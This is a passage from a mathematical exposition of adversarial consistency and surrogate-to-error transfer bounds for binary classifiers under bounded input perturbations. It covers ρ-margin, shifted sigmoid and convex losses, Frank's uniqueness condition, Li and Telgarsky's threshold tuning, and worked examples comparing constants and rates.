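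This is also the only case where the right-hand side can be computed without estimating the minimum surrogate risk. If the adversarial logistic risk on the distribution is 0.03, the adversarial error is at most 0.043. Better training can reduce the right-hand side to zero only on such data.

The constant $1/\phi(0)$ cannot be improved. If all the data have label +1 and $f$ is 0 everywhere, the error is 1, the surrogate risk is $\phi(0)$, and both minima are 0.

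### An example with noisy labels

Frank gives an example in which convex losses have a linear bound even though the labels are noisy. The inputs are uniform on two intervals of length 1, $[-1-\delta,-\delta]$ and $[\delta,1+\delta]$. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. The budget $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$, so the attacker cannot move an input past the middle of the gap.

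Leaving the data in place is an optimal attack. To see why, let $f^*$ have the best score for $\eta=1/4$ to the left of 0 and the best score for $\eta=3/4$ to the right. For the hinge loss these scores are −1 and +1. An attacker gains nothing against $f^*$, because the score is constant on everything an input can reach (if $\varepsilon=\delta$, two endpoints can reach 0, but they have probability zero). The adversarial surrogate risk of $f^*$ therefore equals the minimum ordinary risk, and no function can have a lower risk under attack. With the data left in place, $\eta^*$ is 1/4 or 3/4 everywhere, so Massart's condition holds with $\alpha=1/4$.

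The lowest possible error is 0.25, with or without the attacker. For the hinge loss, $C^*_\phi(1/4)=0.5$, so $\Delta_{1/4}=0.5$ and the constant is 5.24. An excess hinge risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an adversarial error of at most 0.302. For the exponential loss, the constant is 19.5, so the same excess risk guarantees an adversarial error of at most 0.445.

Noise alone is harmless in this example. The gap between the intervals keeps the attacker from mixing the 1/4 inputs with the 3/4 inputs, so the two labels are never equally likely.

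### How much smaller the constants could be

Frank describes the optimality of these bounds as an open problem. The earlier examples limit how small the constants can be, and for two of the losses they settle whether the bounds are optimal.

Start with an adversarially consistent loss and the two classes that share a ball. The function $f_n$ has an excess error of 1/2 there, and its excess surrogate risk, $\phi(-1/n)-C^*_\phi(1/2)$, tends to $\Delta_0$. Any constant that works for all data must be at least

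$$\frac{1}{2\Delta_0}=\frac{1}{2\,(\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2))}.$$

For the ρ-margin loss the lower limit is 1, so the constant of Frank and Niles-Weed is the best possible. The constant in the general theorem, $2.62/\Delta_0$, is $3+\sqrt5\approx5.24$ times the lower limit.

The ball also shows where the general proof is loose. The optimal attack leaves the data in place, where almost every input has a score of $-1/n$. Inputs with label +1 are already misclassified and have no additional error, while inputs with label −1 all have additional error. Both classes contribute equally to the surrogate excess, but the proof bounds each class's errors by that class's excess alone. The excess from the +1 inputs therefore goes unused, which loosens the bound by a factor of 2. The other factor of 2.62 comes from the −1 inputs. Their surrogate excess is almost the full $\Delta_0$, but the proof uses only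 $(1-t)\Delta_0$ of it and reserves part of that for ordinary errors, which do not exist when labels are coin tosses.

A similar calculation works for data with a positive margin. In Frank's example, replace the label probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 by $1/2-\alpha$ and $1/2+\alpha$, and let $f$ alternate between $1/n$ and $-1/n$ on strips so narrow that every input can reach both signs. The adversarial error is 1 and the minimum is $1/2-\alpha$. The excess surrogate risk tends to $\Delta_\alpha$. So a constant that holds for all data with margin $\alpha$ is at least

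$$\frac{1/2+\alpha}{\Delta_\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=1/4$ the general constant is 3.5 times this limit. At $\alpha=1/2$ the limit is $1/\phi(0)$, the constant for data without unavoidable errors.

### The exact constant for the shifted sigmoid

For the shifted sigmoid, the lower limit is $1/(2\phi(0)-1)$, and a direct argument shows that this constant is also sufficient. Let $N_t$ be the share of inputs whose smallest reachable margin is at most $t$. The loss at margin $s$ is the total of its slopes $w(t)=-\phi'(t)$ over all $t\ge s$, so the surrogate risk is a weighted sum of these shares:

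$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(t)\,N_t\,dt.$$

Two facts about $N_t$ are enough. For $t>0$, $N_t$ includes every input that the attacker can push into the wrong class, so $N_t\ge R^\varepsilon(f)$. Also, $N_t+N_{-t}\ge 2R^\varepsilon_*$ for any $t>0$. The +1 inputs in $N_t$ can reach a score of $t$ or less, and the −1 inputs in $N_{-t}$ can reach about $t$ or more. Together they include every adversarial error of the classifier that predicts +1 when $f>t$, so their total is at least $R^\varepsilon_*$, the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier. The −1 inputs in $N_t$ and the +1 inputs in $N_{-t}$ also total at least $R^\varepsilon_*$, because they include the adversarial errors of the classifier with threshold $-t$.

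The slope of the shifted sigmoid is a symmetric bell centred at $\tau$, so $w(t)>w(-t)$ for every positive $t$. Pair the whole weight at $-t$ with an equal part of the weight at $t$, and apply the second fact to the pair and the first fact to what is left over at $t$. The weights at positive $t$ add up to $\phi(0)$ and those at negative $t$ to $1-\phi(0)$, which gives

$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)\;\ge\;(2\phi(0)-1)\,R^\varepsilon(f)+2\,(1-\phi(0))\,R^\varepsilon_*.$$

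The minimum surrogate risk is at most $R^\varepsilon_*$, because for scores that are very large in both directions the loss is almost the error count. Subtracting it leaves

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;\frac{1+e^{-\tau}}{1-e^{-\tau}}\,\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}\big),$$

and the ball shows that no smaller constant is possible. The constant is 2.16 at $\tau=1$, 1.31 at $\tau=2$ and 1.01 at $\tau=5$. With $\varepsilon=0$ the same inequality covers the case without an attacker, where it halves the constant in the standard linear bound. The argument also proves the ρ-margin bound, since that loss has no slope at negative margins. It fails for convex losses, whose slope is at least as steep at $-t$ as at $t$.

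### The constants compared

The table gives the general constant and the lower limit for several losses. For the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid, the bound is also proven with the lower limit as its constant. For the convex losses, the best constant lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Loss | $\alpha$ | $\Delta_\alpha$ | General constant | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 0 | 0.5 | 5.24 | 1 |
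| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau=1$ | 0 | 0.231 | 11.3 | 2.16 |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau=2$ | 0 | 0.381 | 6.9 | 1.31 |
| Hinge | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Squared hinge | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Exponential | 0.25 | 0.134 | 19.5 | 5.6 |
| Logistic | 0.25 | 0.131 | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| Logistic, rescaled to $\phi(0)=1$ | 0.25 | 0.189 | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| Hinge | 0.05 | 0.1 | 26 | 5.5 |
| Exponential | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 520 | 110 |

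The two logistic rows show the same loss at different scales, so scale alone can change a constant. At $\alpha=0.25$, the unscaled logistic loss has almost the same constant as the exponential loss, but when the logistic loss is rescaled so that both equal 1 at margin 0, its constant is about 30% smaller. The hinge and exponential losses both have $\phi(0)=1$, so scale does not explain the difference between their constants at $\alpha=0.05$. For small $\alpha$, $\Delta_\alpha$ is $2\alpha$ for the hinge loss and about $2\alpha^2$ for the exponential loss, so halving $\alpha$ doubles the hinge constant and roughly quadruples the exponential one.

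A bound with a constant of 520 is of little use in practice, because guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.05 would require an excess exponential risk below 0.0001. A better proof could not help much, since the constant cannot be lower than 110, which still requires an excess risk below 0.0005. The ρ-margin loss gives the same guarantee at an excess risk of 0.05, with no condition on the data, although 0.05 may be harder to reach in training because this loss is flat for most margins.

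Convexity helps less under attack than in the standard case. Without an attacker, a convex loss has the constant $2\alpha/\Delta_\alpha$ under Massart's condition. For the hinge loss, this constant is 1 at every $\alpha$. Under attack, the hinge constant is at least 1.5 at $\alpha=0.25$ and at least 5.5 at $\alpha=0.05$. For example, at an input with $\eta=0.55$, an excess hinge risk of 0.1 allows an excess error of only 0.1 without an attacker, but 0.55 when the attacker can reach both signs.

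## Bounds for convex losses that depend on the data distribution

Convex losses have no adversarial transfer bound that holds for every data distribution. Their linear bound requires Massart's condition, under which the label probability $\eta^*$ stays a fixed distance from 1/2 after the optimal attack. Many distributions violate this condition even though few attacked inputs have $\eta^*$ near 1/2, for example when $\eta^*$ varies continuously from below 1/2 to above it. A convex loss still has a transfer bound on such data, with a rate that depends on how rare those inputs are.

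### When the best classifier is essentially unique

An adversarial Bayes classifier minimizes adversarial classification risk. There are usually many such classifiers, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that how they differ determines whether a convex loss is consistent.

Each classifier is represented here by the region it labels +1. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies inside $A_1\cup A_2$ is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, relabeling any of the points where they disagree does not raise the adversarial error. If this holds for every pair of adversarial Bayes classifiers, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

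For example, let the −1 inputs fill $[-1.2,-0.2]$ and the +1 inputs fill $[0.2,1.2]$, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1 both make no errors under attack. They disagree only between −0.1 and 0.1, where the attacker cannot move any input, so the labels there have no effect and the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

Suppose instead that there is no gap, so the classes fill $[-1,0]$ and $[0,1]$. Thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1 are again both optimal, each with an adversarial error of 0.1. But the attacker can now move inputs of both classes into the region between the thresholds. If a classifier's labels alternate on narrow strips there, the error rises to 0.2, as it did for the alternating function in the hinge loss counterexample. The two thresholds are therefore not equivalent up to degeneracy.

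Frank proves that if the data distribution has a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The theorem also covers non-convex losses with $C^*_\phi(1/2)=\phi(0)$, such as the ordinary sigmoid.

The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack puts no mass on points with $\eta^*=1/2$. This condition implies uniqueness because an adversarial Bayes classifier must also be optimal against an attacker who commits to that attack, so it must predict the likelier label almost everywhere that $\eta^*\ne1/2$. If the points with $\eta^*=1/2$ have no mass, two such classifiers can disagree only where the attack puts no mass.

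In one dimension, calculus shows why ties and uniqueness are related. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of the two classes, and predict +1 above a threshold $c$. The attacker defeats +1 inputs up to $c+\varepsilon$ and −1 inputs from $c-\varepsilon$ upwards, so the adversarial error changes with $c$ at the rate

$$p_1(c+\varepsilon)-p_0(c-\varepsilon).$$

If the optimal attack shifts the classes towards each other by $\varepsilon$, these are the two attacked densities at $c$, and the rate is zero exactly where $\eta^*(c)=1/2$. On the touching intervals, the rate is zero for every $c$ between −0.1 and 0.1, so the error is constant there and many thresholds are optimal.

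Frank shows that, in one dimension, checking conditions like this one at the boundary points is enough to find every adversarial Bayes classifier up to equivalence. For two Gaussian classes with the same mean and different variances, the classifier is unique up to equivalence at every budget. For two Gaussian classes with equal variances, it is unique only if the budget is less than half the distance between their means. No general method exists for higher dimensions, and Frank leaves open which natural conditions on the data guarantee uniqueness.

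### Frank's bound

Consistency gives no rate, but Frank later proved a transfer bound that applies whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This uniqueness guarantees that the surrogate risk has an optimal attack with no mass at $\eta^*=1/2$, which the bound uses.

The first ingredient is the inverse of the Ψ-transform, which gives the transfer bound without an attacker. The second measures how common near-ties are after the attack:

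$$h(z)=\mathbb P^*\big(|\eta^*-\tfrac12|\le z\big).$$

Frank replaces $h$ by its concave envelope $H$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $h$. If ties have no mass, then $h(0)=0$, and Frank shows that $H$ is continuous and $H(0)=0$.

Let $\delta$ be the excess surrogate risk of $f$, and let $u=\Psi^{-1}(\delta/6)$. Then

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;6u+6\sqrt{2e\,H(u)\,\ln\frac{1}{2H(u)}}.$$

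The proof supports this form when $H(u)$ is at most $1/(2e)$, about 0.18. For larger values, the second term should be 6. Frank's formula takes the smaller of 1 and the square root at every value of $H$, so the bound would wrongly shrink again as $H(u)$ approaches 1/2.

The proof starts with the same three cases as the linear bound. Frank shows that each input with additional error contributes at least $\tfrac12\Psi(|2\eta^*-1|)$ to the excess surrogate risk. Under Massart's condition this contribution has a positive minimum, but here it can be arbitrarily small.

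To handle the small contributions, Frank separates the closeness to a tie from the surrogate excess with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the square root of a product of two averages. One of these averages is

$$\int H\big(|\eta^*-\tfrac12|\big)^{-r}\,d\mathbb P^*,$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. It is finite because $H\ge h$ and the integral of $y^{-r}$ from 0 to 1 is finite. The other average is at most $H$, evaluated near $\Psi^{-1}(\delta)$ and raised to the power $r$. Jensen's inequality gives this second estimate, and it is the reason that the proof needs a concave function. One would like to take $r=1$, but the first integral can then diverge. The best choice of $r$ just below 1 produces the logarithm. The factor of 6 comes from adding up three cases for each of two labels.

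Suppose that $H(z)\approx\kappa z$ for small $z$. For the hinge loss, $\Psi^{-1}(\delta)=\delta$, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{\delta\ln(1/\delta)}$. For the exponential and logistic losses, $\Psi^{-1}(\delta)\approx\sqrt{2\delta}$, so the bound is of order $\delta^{1/4}\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. Without an attacker, the same proportion of near-ties gives rates of $\delta$ for the hinge loss and $\delta^{2/3}$ for the exponential and logistic losses.

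The constants are also large. Since $H$ is concave with $H(0)=0$ and $H(1/2)=1$, $H(z)\ge 2z$ for every distribution. The bound therefore exceeds 1, and so gives no information, unless the excess risk is below about 0.0024 for the hinge loss or about $5\times10^{-7}$ for the exponential loss.

### A sharper bound from the same decomposition

A simpler argument gives better rates. It is a calculation from Frank's decomposition of the excess risk, not a published theorem. For every function $f$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

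$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;h(t)+\frac{\delta}{\Psi(2t)}+\Psi^{-1}(\delta).$$

To prove it, take an input with label +1 and additional error. Let $s>0$ be its score after the optimal attack. An attacker who responds to $f$ can bring the input to a score of 0 or less, which raises its loss by at least $\phi(0)-\phi(s)$. There is also the ordinary excess at the attacked point, which is

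$$\eta^*\phi(s)+(1-\eta^*)\phi(-s)-C^*_\phi(\eta^*)\;\ge\;\phi(s)-C^*_\phi(\eta^*),$$

because $\phi(-s)\ge\phi(s)$. Adding the two cancels $\phi(s)$. The input therefore contributes at least $\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta^*)=\Psi(|2\eta^*-1|)$ to the excess surrogate risk, whatever its score. This is twice Frank's estimate and makes the division into large and small scores unnecessary. Inputs with label −1 work the same way.

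Among the inputs with additional error, those where $\eta^*$ is within $t$ of 1/2 have a total mass of at most $h(t)$. Each of the others contributes at least $\Psi(2t)$ to the excess surrogate risk. The contributions of all inputs add up to $\delta$, so the others have a total mass of at most $\delta/\Psi(2t)$. The remaining term, $\Psi^{-1}(\delta)$, is the standard transfer bound applied to the ordinary errors on the attacked data.

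If $h(t)\le\kappa t$, choosing the best $t$ gives

$$\sqrt{2\kappa\delta}+\delta\quad\text{for the hinge loss},\qquad \tfrac32\,\kappa^{2/3}\delta^{1/3}+\sqrt{2\delta}\quad\text{for the exponential and logistic losses}.$$

The rates are therefore $\delta^{1/2}$ and $\delta^{1/3}$, with no logarithm. They are still slower than the rates without an attacker. If the attacker can reach both signs from a point where the two labels are almost equally likely, the excess error there is at least 1/2, whereas without an attacker it is almost zero.

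The inequality uses $h$ itself instead of its concave envelope, so it can give faster rates when the data has very few near-ties. If $h(t)$ is of order $t^q$, the rate for the hinge loss is $\delta^{q/(q+1)}$, whose exponent approaches 1 as $q$ grows. For the exponential and logistic losses, the rate is $\delta^{q/(q+2)}$ up to $q=2$. For larger $q$, the last term, which is about $\sqrt{2\delta}$, limits the rate to $\sqrt\delta$. The low-noise bound from the standard case, applied to the attacked data, limits the ordinary errors to order $\delta^{(q+1)/(q+2)}$. Replacing the last term with this bound gives the rate $\delta^{q/(q+2)}$ for every $q$. The rate from Frank's bound is the same for every $q\ge1$, because $H(z)$ is at least $2z$ even if $h$ is much smaller.

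Massart's condition is the extreme case, where $h(t)=0$ for every $t$ below $\alpha$. Additional errors then have a total mass of at most $\delta/\Delta_\alpha$, and for a convex loss the ordinary errors add at most $2\alpha\delta/\Delta_\alpha$. The result is a linear bound with the constant

$$\frac{1+2\alpha}{\Delta_\alpha},$$

exactly twice the lower limit from the ball-type examples. For the hinge loss at $\alpha=0.25$ the constant is 3, compared with 5.24 in Frank's linear theorem and a lower limit of 1.5.

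The inequality also bounds the excess error when uniqueness fails. If $t$ tends to 0 more slowly than $\delta$ does, the right-hand side tends to the mass of exact ties, $\mathbb P^*(\eta^*=1/2)$. So even when a convex loss is inconsistent for some distribution, the excess error it leaves in the limit is at most the mass of ties. On the touching intervals this mass is 0.2, and the alternating function has an excess error of 0.1.

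### The slower rates are real

An example with sloping densities shows that no better proof could recover the rates of the standard case. Let $\varepsilon=0.1$. The density of the −1 inputs falls linearly from 1 at −0.1 to 0 at 0.9, and the density of the +1 inputs rises linearly from 0 at 0.1 to 1 at 1.1. Shifting each class by 0.1 towards the other is an optimal attack, for the same reason as in the example with touching intervals. The attacked inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, with $\eta^*(x)=x$ and $h(z)=2z$.

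Only one point has $\eta^*=1/2$, so the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Every convex loss listed in the first section is therefore adversarially consistent for this distribution. A threshold at 0.5 attains the minimum adversarial error of 0.25.

Suppose a function has score −1 to the left of 0.4 and +1 to the right of 0.6. In between, it alternates between $1/n$ and $-1/n$ on strips narrower than 0.2, with $1/n$ on the leftmost strip and $-1/n$ on the rightmost. The attacker can then cause a misclassification on every input that the optimal attack moves into $[0.4,0.6]$. For large $n$, the adversarial hinge risk is close to 0.52, compared with a minimum of 0.50. The adversarial error is 0.36, which is 0.11 above its minimum.

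If the alternating region instead extends from $1/2-t$ to $1/2+t$, the excess error is $t+t^2$ and the excess hinge risk approaches $2t^2$. The excess error is therefore of order $\sqrt\delta$. For the exponential loss, with the best scores outside the region, the excess surrogate risk is about $\tfrac43t^3$, so the excess error is of order $\delta^{1/3}$. Both rates match the split bound. The strips can be narrower than any positive budget, so even a very small budget produces these slower rates.

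The table compares this function with the guarantees for the same data. The column without an attacker uses the standard bounds for a distribution with the same label noise.

| Loss | $\delta$ | Bound without an attacker | Excess error of the alternating function | Split bound | Frank's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $10^{-4}$ | 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.25 |
| Hinge | $10^{-6}$ | 0.000001 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 | 0.030 |
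| Exponential | $10^{-4}$ | 0.0065 | 0.044 | 0.12 | above 1 |
| Exponential | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0003 | 0.0092 | 0.025 | above 1 |
| Exponential | $10^{-8}$ | 0.00001 | 0.0020 | 0.0053 | 0.44 |

The split bound is about three times the true excess error of the alternating function. Most of that gap arises because the proof handles inputs on either side of $t$ crudely.

The slow rates describe the worst function with a given surrogate risk, which training may not find. The alternating function changes sign many times in a narrow region, but on this data any non-decreasing score has an excess error of at most $\delta$ for the hinge loss.

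Neither bound is easy to evaluate on real data, because $h$ depends on the optimal attack. One would need the label probabilities after that attack, and label probabilities near 1/2 are hard to estimate even without an attacker.

### Tuning the threshold after training

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) gives a guarantee for convex losses that needs no condition on near-ties. Li and Telgarsky train with a convex loss as usual, then choose the score threshold for predicting +1 instead of fixing it at 0.

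Their theorem covers nonnegative, non-increasing convex losses that tend to 0 at large margins and have a continuous derivative. The inputs lie in a bounded region, and the attacker may use quite general sets of perturbations, including the usual distance limits. Suppose there are constants $c>0$ and $s\ge1$ such that $\Psi(\theta)\ge(\theta/c)^s$ for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Then for every $f$

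$$\inf_b R^\varepsilon(f-b)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;\frac{3^{\,1-1/s}\,c}{2}\,\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}\big)^{1/s},$$

where $b$ ranges over all real numbers. The surrogate risk on the right is that of the original function $f$, before anyone adjusts the threshold.

For the logistic and exponential losses, $c=\sqrt2$ and $s=2$ give a bound of about $1.22\sqrt\delta$. For the squared hinge loss, the bound is $0.87\sqrt\delta$. The smooth convex loss of Mohri and Zhong satisfies $\Psi(\theta)\ge\theta$, so its bound is $\delta/2$. This loss has no transfer bound under attack when the threshold is fixed at 0, but tuning the threshold gives it a linear bound for all data.

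### Why moving the threshold helps

In the counterexamples, the scores of mixed sign are all very close to 0. On the ball, every score of $f_n$ is either $1/n$ or $-1/n$, so a threshold just above $1/n$ labels every input −1, which has the minimum error of 1/2. On the sloping densities, raising the alternating function's threshold to just above $1/n$ lowers its adversarial error from 0.36 to 0.26.

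Li and Telgarsky turn this into a proof by writing the surrogate risk as a sum over thresholds. Let $A_b$ be the share of inputs with label +1 that the attacker can bring to a score of at most $b$, and let $B_b$ be the share with label −1 that the attacker can bring above $b$. Then $R^\varepsilon(f-b)=A_b+B_b$, and

$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(-\phi'(b)\,A_b-\phi'(-b)\,B_b\big)\,db.$$

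At each threshold, the integrand is an adversarial error count that weights mistakes on the two labels differently. Li and Telgarsky also prove that a single function minimises all these weighted errors, each at its own threshold. The excess surrogate risk is therefore the integral of the excess weighted errors, which are all nonnegative.

The hinge loss does not have a continuous derivative, but the same argument works and is especially simple. For every $b$ between −1 and 1 both weights are 1, so

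$$\int_{-1}^{1}\big(R^\varepsilon(f-b)-R^\varepsilon_*\big)\,db\;\le\;\delta.$$

The average excess error over these thresholds is at most $\delta/2$, so the best threshold also has excess error at most $\delta/2$. For $f_n$ on the ball, the excess error is 1/2 for thresholds between $-1/n$ and $1/n$ and 0 for all others. Its integral over the thresholds is $1/n$, which equals the excess hinge risk. A function with almost no excess surrogate risk can have large excess error at the threshold 0, but not at every threshold.

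For the logistic loss, the two weights are equal only at $b=0$ and differ more as $b$ grows, so only thresholds near 0 are informative about the unweighted error. Averaging over thresholds within a distance $w$ of 0 gives a bound of $\delta/w+w/4$, where the second term accounts for the unequal weights. This bound is smallest at $w=2\sqrt\delta$, where it equals $\sqrt\delta$. The calculation explains the square root and slightly improves the constant of 1.22.

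### What the tuned threshold costs

The guarantee applies to the best threshold, and finding it requires labelled data not used in training. For each +1 example, the attack searches for the smallest score that an allowed perturbation can produce, and for each −1 example, the largest. These scores do not depend on the threshold $b$, so one attack per example is enough to compare all thresholds.

The comparison depends on the strength of the attack, because an attack that misses the worst perturbation underestimates the error, possibly by different amounts at different thresholds. Sampling error is also about one percentage point for an error rate near 50% measured on 10,000 examples. An excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 may guarantee that an excellent threshold exists even if we can't identify it from the sample.

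For the hinge loss, one can avoid the tuning data by drawing the threshold at random between −1 and 1. The expected excess error is then at most $\delta/2$, even if the attacker sees the threshold before choosing the perturbations. This bound holds only on average over draws, and an unlucky draw can give a much larger excess error.

Li and Telgarsky argue that their result removes the objection to convex losses in adversarial training. They are right about the scores that training produces, since some threshold turns them into a nearly optimal classifier, but the result does not make the usual classifier, with its threshold at 0, consistent. The ρ-margin loss, by contrast, has its linear bound at that threshold without tuning. The argument also relies on having a single threshold to adjust, and Li and Telgarsky leave problems with three or more labels open.

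They also prove that gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss, stopped early, can bring the right-hand side of their inequality to zero for networks with one hidden layer. With $n$ training examples, about $\sqrt n$ hidden units and suitable step sizes, the adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum over all measurable functions as $n$ grows. With a well-chosen threshold, the network's adversarial classification error then tends to the optimum for general data, including data with noisy labels.

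The theorem assumes that the training attack always finds the worst perturbation, which no efficient algorithm is known to do for neural networks. It also requires the weights to stay close to their random starting values, and its estimate of the sampling error grows with the width of the network when the perturbation budget is positive. The result therefore proves that convex training can succeed in principle, but under conditions far from those used to train large networks.

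## What the size of the perturbation does to the bounds

If a transfer bound holds for every data distribution, its constant does not depend on the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, because the units of the input are arbitrary. Measuring inputs in centimetres instead of metres multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 100 but leaves both adversarial risks unchanged, so a constant that works for every distribution at one positive budget works at every other positive budget. The budget still changes the best achievable risks. In bounds that depend on the data, it also changes the guarantee, because it determines how far the optimal attack can push $\eta^*$ towards 1/2.

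### Losses with a bound for all data

The ρ-margin bound is the same at every budget, but the minimum adversarial error rises with the budget, because a larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does. If the two classes have equal mass and the attacker can make them coincide, the minimum is 1/2. The bound is still correct, but it is then relative to an error that a constant classifier also achieves.

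A budget of zero is a separate case because changing units cannot make it positive. For the ρ-margin loss, the best constant is 1 with or without an attacker. For the shifted sigmoid with $\tau=1$, calculation gives a best constant of $1/\phi(0)\approx1.37$ without an attacker and 2.16 at every positive budget. The worst case without an attacker is a score of 0 at an input whose label is certainly +1, where the excess error is 1 and the excess surrogate risk is 0.731. With an attacker, the worst case is two classes on one ball, where the excess error is 1/2 and the excess surrogate risk is only 0.231.

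### Classes with a gap between them

When the lowest possible adversarial classification risk is zero, the constant in the bound is $1/\phi(0)$, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ matters only because it affects whether this condition holds. Data with a density meet the condition as long as the two classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

Let the classes be uniform on $[-1-g,-g]$ and $[g,1+g]$, with mass 1/2 each. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly larger than $g$, the attacker can make the classes overlap on an interval of width $2(\varepsilon-g)$, where both labels are equally likely. Convex losses are then no longer consistent for this distribution.

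The resulting damage is small at first. With $g=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.11$, the lowest adversarial error is 0.01. A function that alternates between tiny positive and negative scores on the overlap has an adversarial error of 0.02, even though its hinge risk can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The mass of exact ties, which is 0.02 here, limits the excess error that a convex loss can leave after perfect training.

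### Label noise before and after the attack

A similar overlap can destroy a Massart margin. Frank's example with noisy labels uses the same two intervals, where label +1 has probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right. When $\varepsilon\le g$, the margin is $\alpha=1/4$ before and after the attack.

Now let $\varepsilon$ be slightly larger than $g$. Every threshold between $-(\varepsilon-g)$ and $\varepsilon-g$ has the adversarial error

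$$\tfrac14+\tfrac34(\varepsilon-g),$$

and pairing inputs of opposite label at most $2\varepsilon$ apart shows that no classifier does better. A classifier that alternates between the labels on narrow strips in that range does worse. The adversarial Bayes classifier is therefore not unique up to degeneracy, which means that every optimal attack puts some mass at $\eta^*=1/2$. The margin after the attack drops from 1/4 to 0, and the linear bound for convex losses goes with it, although the clean data still have a margin of 1/4.

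Frank cites another distribution with a Massart margin on clean data for which uniqueness fails, and concludes that a margin on clean data does not guarantee a margin under attack. Measuring label noise by asking several people to label the same images can therefore show how ambiguous the original images are, but applying the linear bound requires the label probabilities after the attack, which also depend on how close the classes are to each other.

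### Two Gaussian classes

The budget has a more gradual effect in Frank's example of two overlapping Gaussian classes. The classes have equal mass and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the mean of the +1 class is a distance $d$ to the right of the other mean. For $\varepsilon<d/2$, an optimal attack shifts each class by $\varepsilon$ towards the other.

To prove this, Frank gives each point the best score for its label probability after the shift. That probability rises from left to right, and the best score never falls as the probability rises, so the function is non-decreasing. The shift is the strongest attack on any non-decreasing function, so the adversarial risk of Frank's function equals the lowest ordinary risk on the shifted data. By the minimax theorem, both the function and the attack are optimal.

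After the attack the means are $m=d-2\varepsilon$ apart. At a distance $x$ to the right of the midpoint,

$$\eta^*(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-mx/\sigma^2}}.$$

Only the midpoint has $\eta^*=1/2$, so convex losses are consistent here, but the curve flattens as $m$ shrinks. For small $z$, the points with $|\eta^*-\tfrac12|\le z$ fill an interval of width about $8\sigma^2z/m$ around the midpoint. Multiplying this width by the density of the attacked data at the midpoint gives $h(z)\approx\kappa z$, where $h(z)$ is the mass of near-ties and

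$$\kappa=\frac{8\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,m}\,e^{-m^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

The June 2025 version of Frank's paper gives $16\sigma^2/m$ as an upper bound on this slope. That expression depends on the units of the input, although label probabilities do not. At $\sigma=m=0.1$ it equals 1.6, which is too small to be an upper bound because the concave envelope $H$ has a slope of at least 2 at zero for every distribution. The formula for $\kappa$ gives 2.8 at the same values.

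Frank also states that $h$ is concave, and so equal to $H$, whenever $d\le\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Differentiating $h$ gives the stricter condition $m\le2\sigma/\sqrt3\approx1.15\sigma$. The difference affects only the first row of the table below, where $H$ has a slope of 2.05 instead of 1.8.

In the table, $\sigma=1$, $d=1.4$, and the excess hinge risk is $\delta=10^{-4}$. The alternating function has scores of −1 on the far left and +1 on the far right, with tiny scores of mixed sign around the midpoint. The second-to-last column gives the sharper bound from the previous section, which is $\sqrt{2\kappa\delta}+\delta$ for the hinge loss, and the last column gives Frank's bound.

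| $\varepsilon$ | $m$ | Lowest adversarial error | $\kappa$ | Excess error of the alternating function | Sharper bound | Frank's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 1.4 | 0.242 | 1.8 | 0.0067 | 0.019 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.309 | 2.8 | 0.0084 | 0.024 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.421 | 7.8 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.46 |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.480 | 32 | 0.028 | 0.080 | 0.84 |

For the same excess surrogate risk, the ρ-margin loss guarantees an excess error of at most 0.0001 in every row. Frank's bound is vacuous at $\varepsilon=0.65$ because the excess error cannot be more than 0.52 anyway.

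The sharper bound grows by a factor of about four from the first row to the last. With this bound, guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.05 requires an excess hinge risk below 0.0007 at very small budgets and below 0.00004 at $\varepsilon=0.65$. Close to the breakdown, $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/m$, so halving the remaining distance to the breakdown halves the excess hinge risk allowed for the same guarantee.

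Curved losses are more sensitive to the size of the perturbation. For the exponential loss, the sharper bound at $\delta=10^{-4}$ is 0.12, 0.15, 0.29 and 0.71 at the four budgets. Near the breakdown, halving $m$ cuts the allowed excess risk to about a quarter, because the main term of the bound is proportional to $\kappa^{2/3}\delta^{1/3}$.

### When the classes coincide

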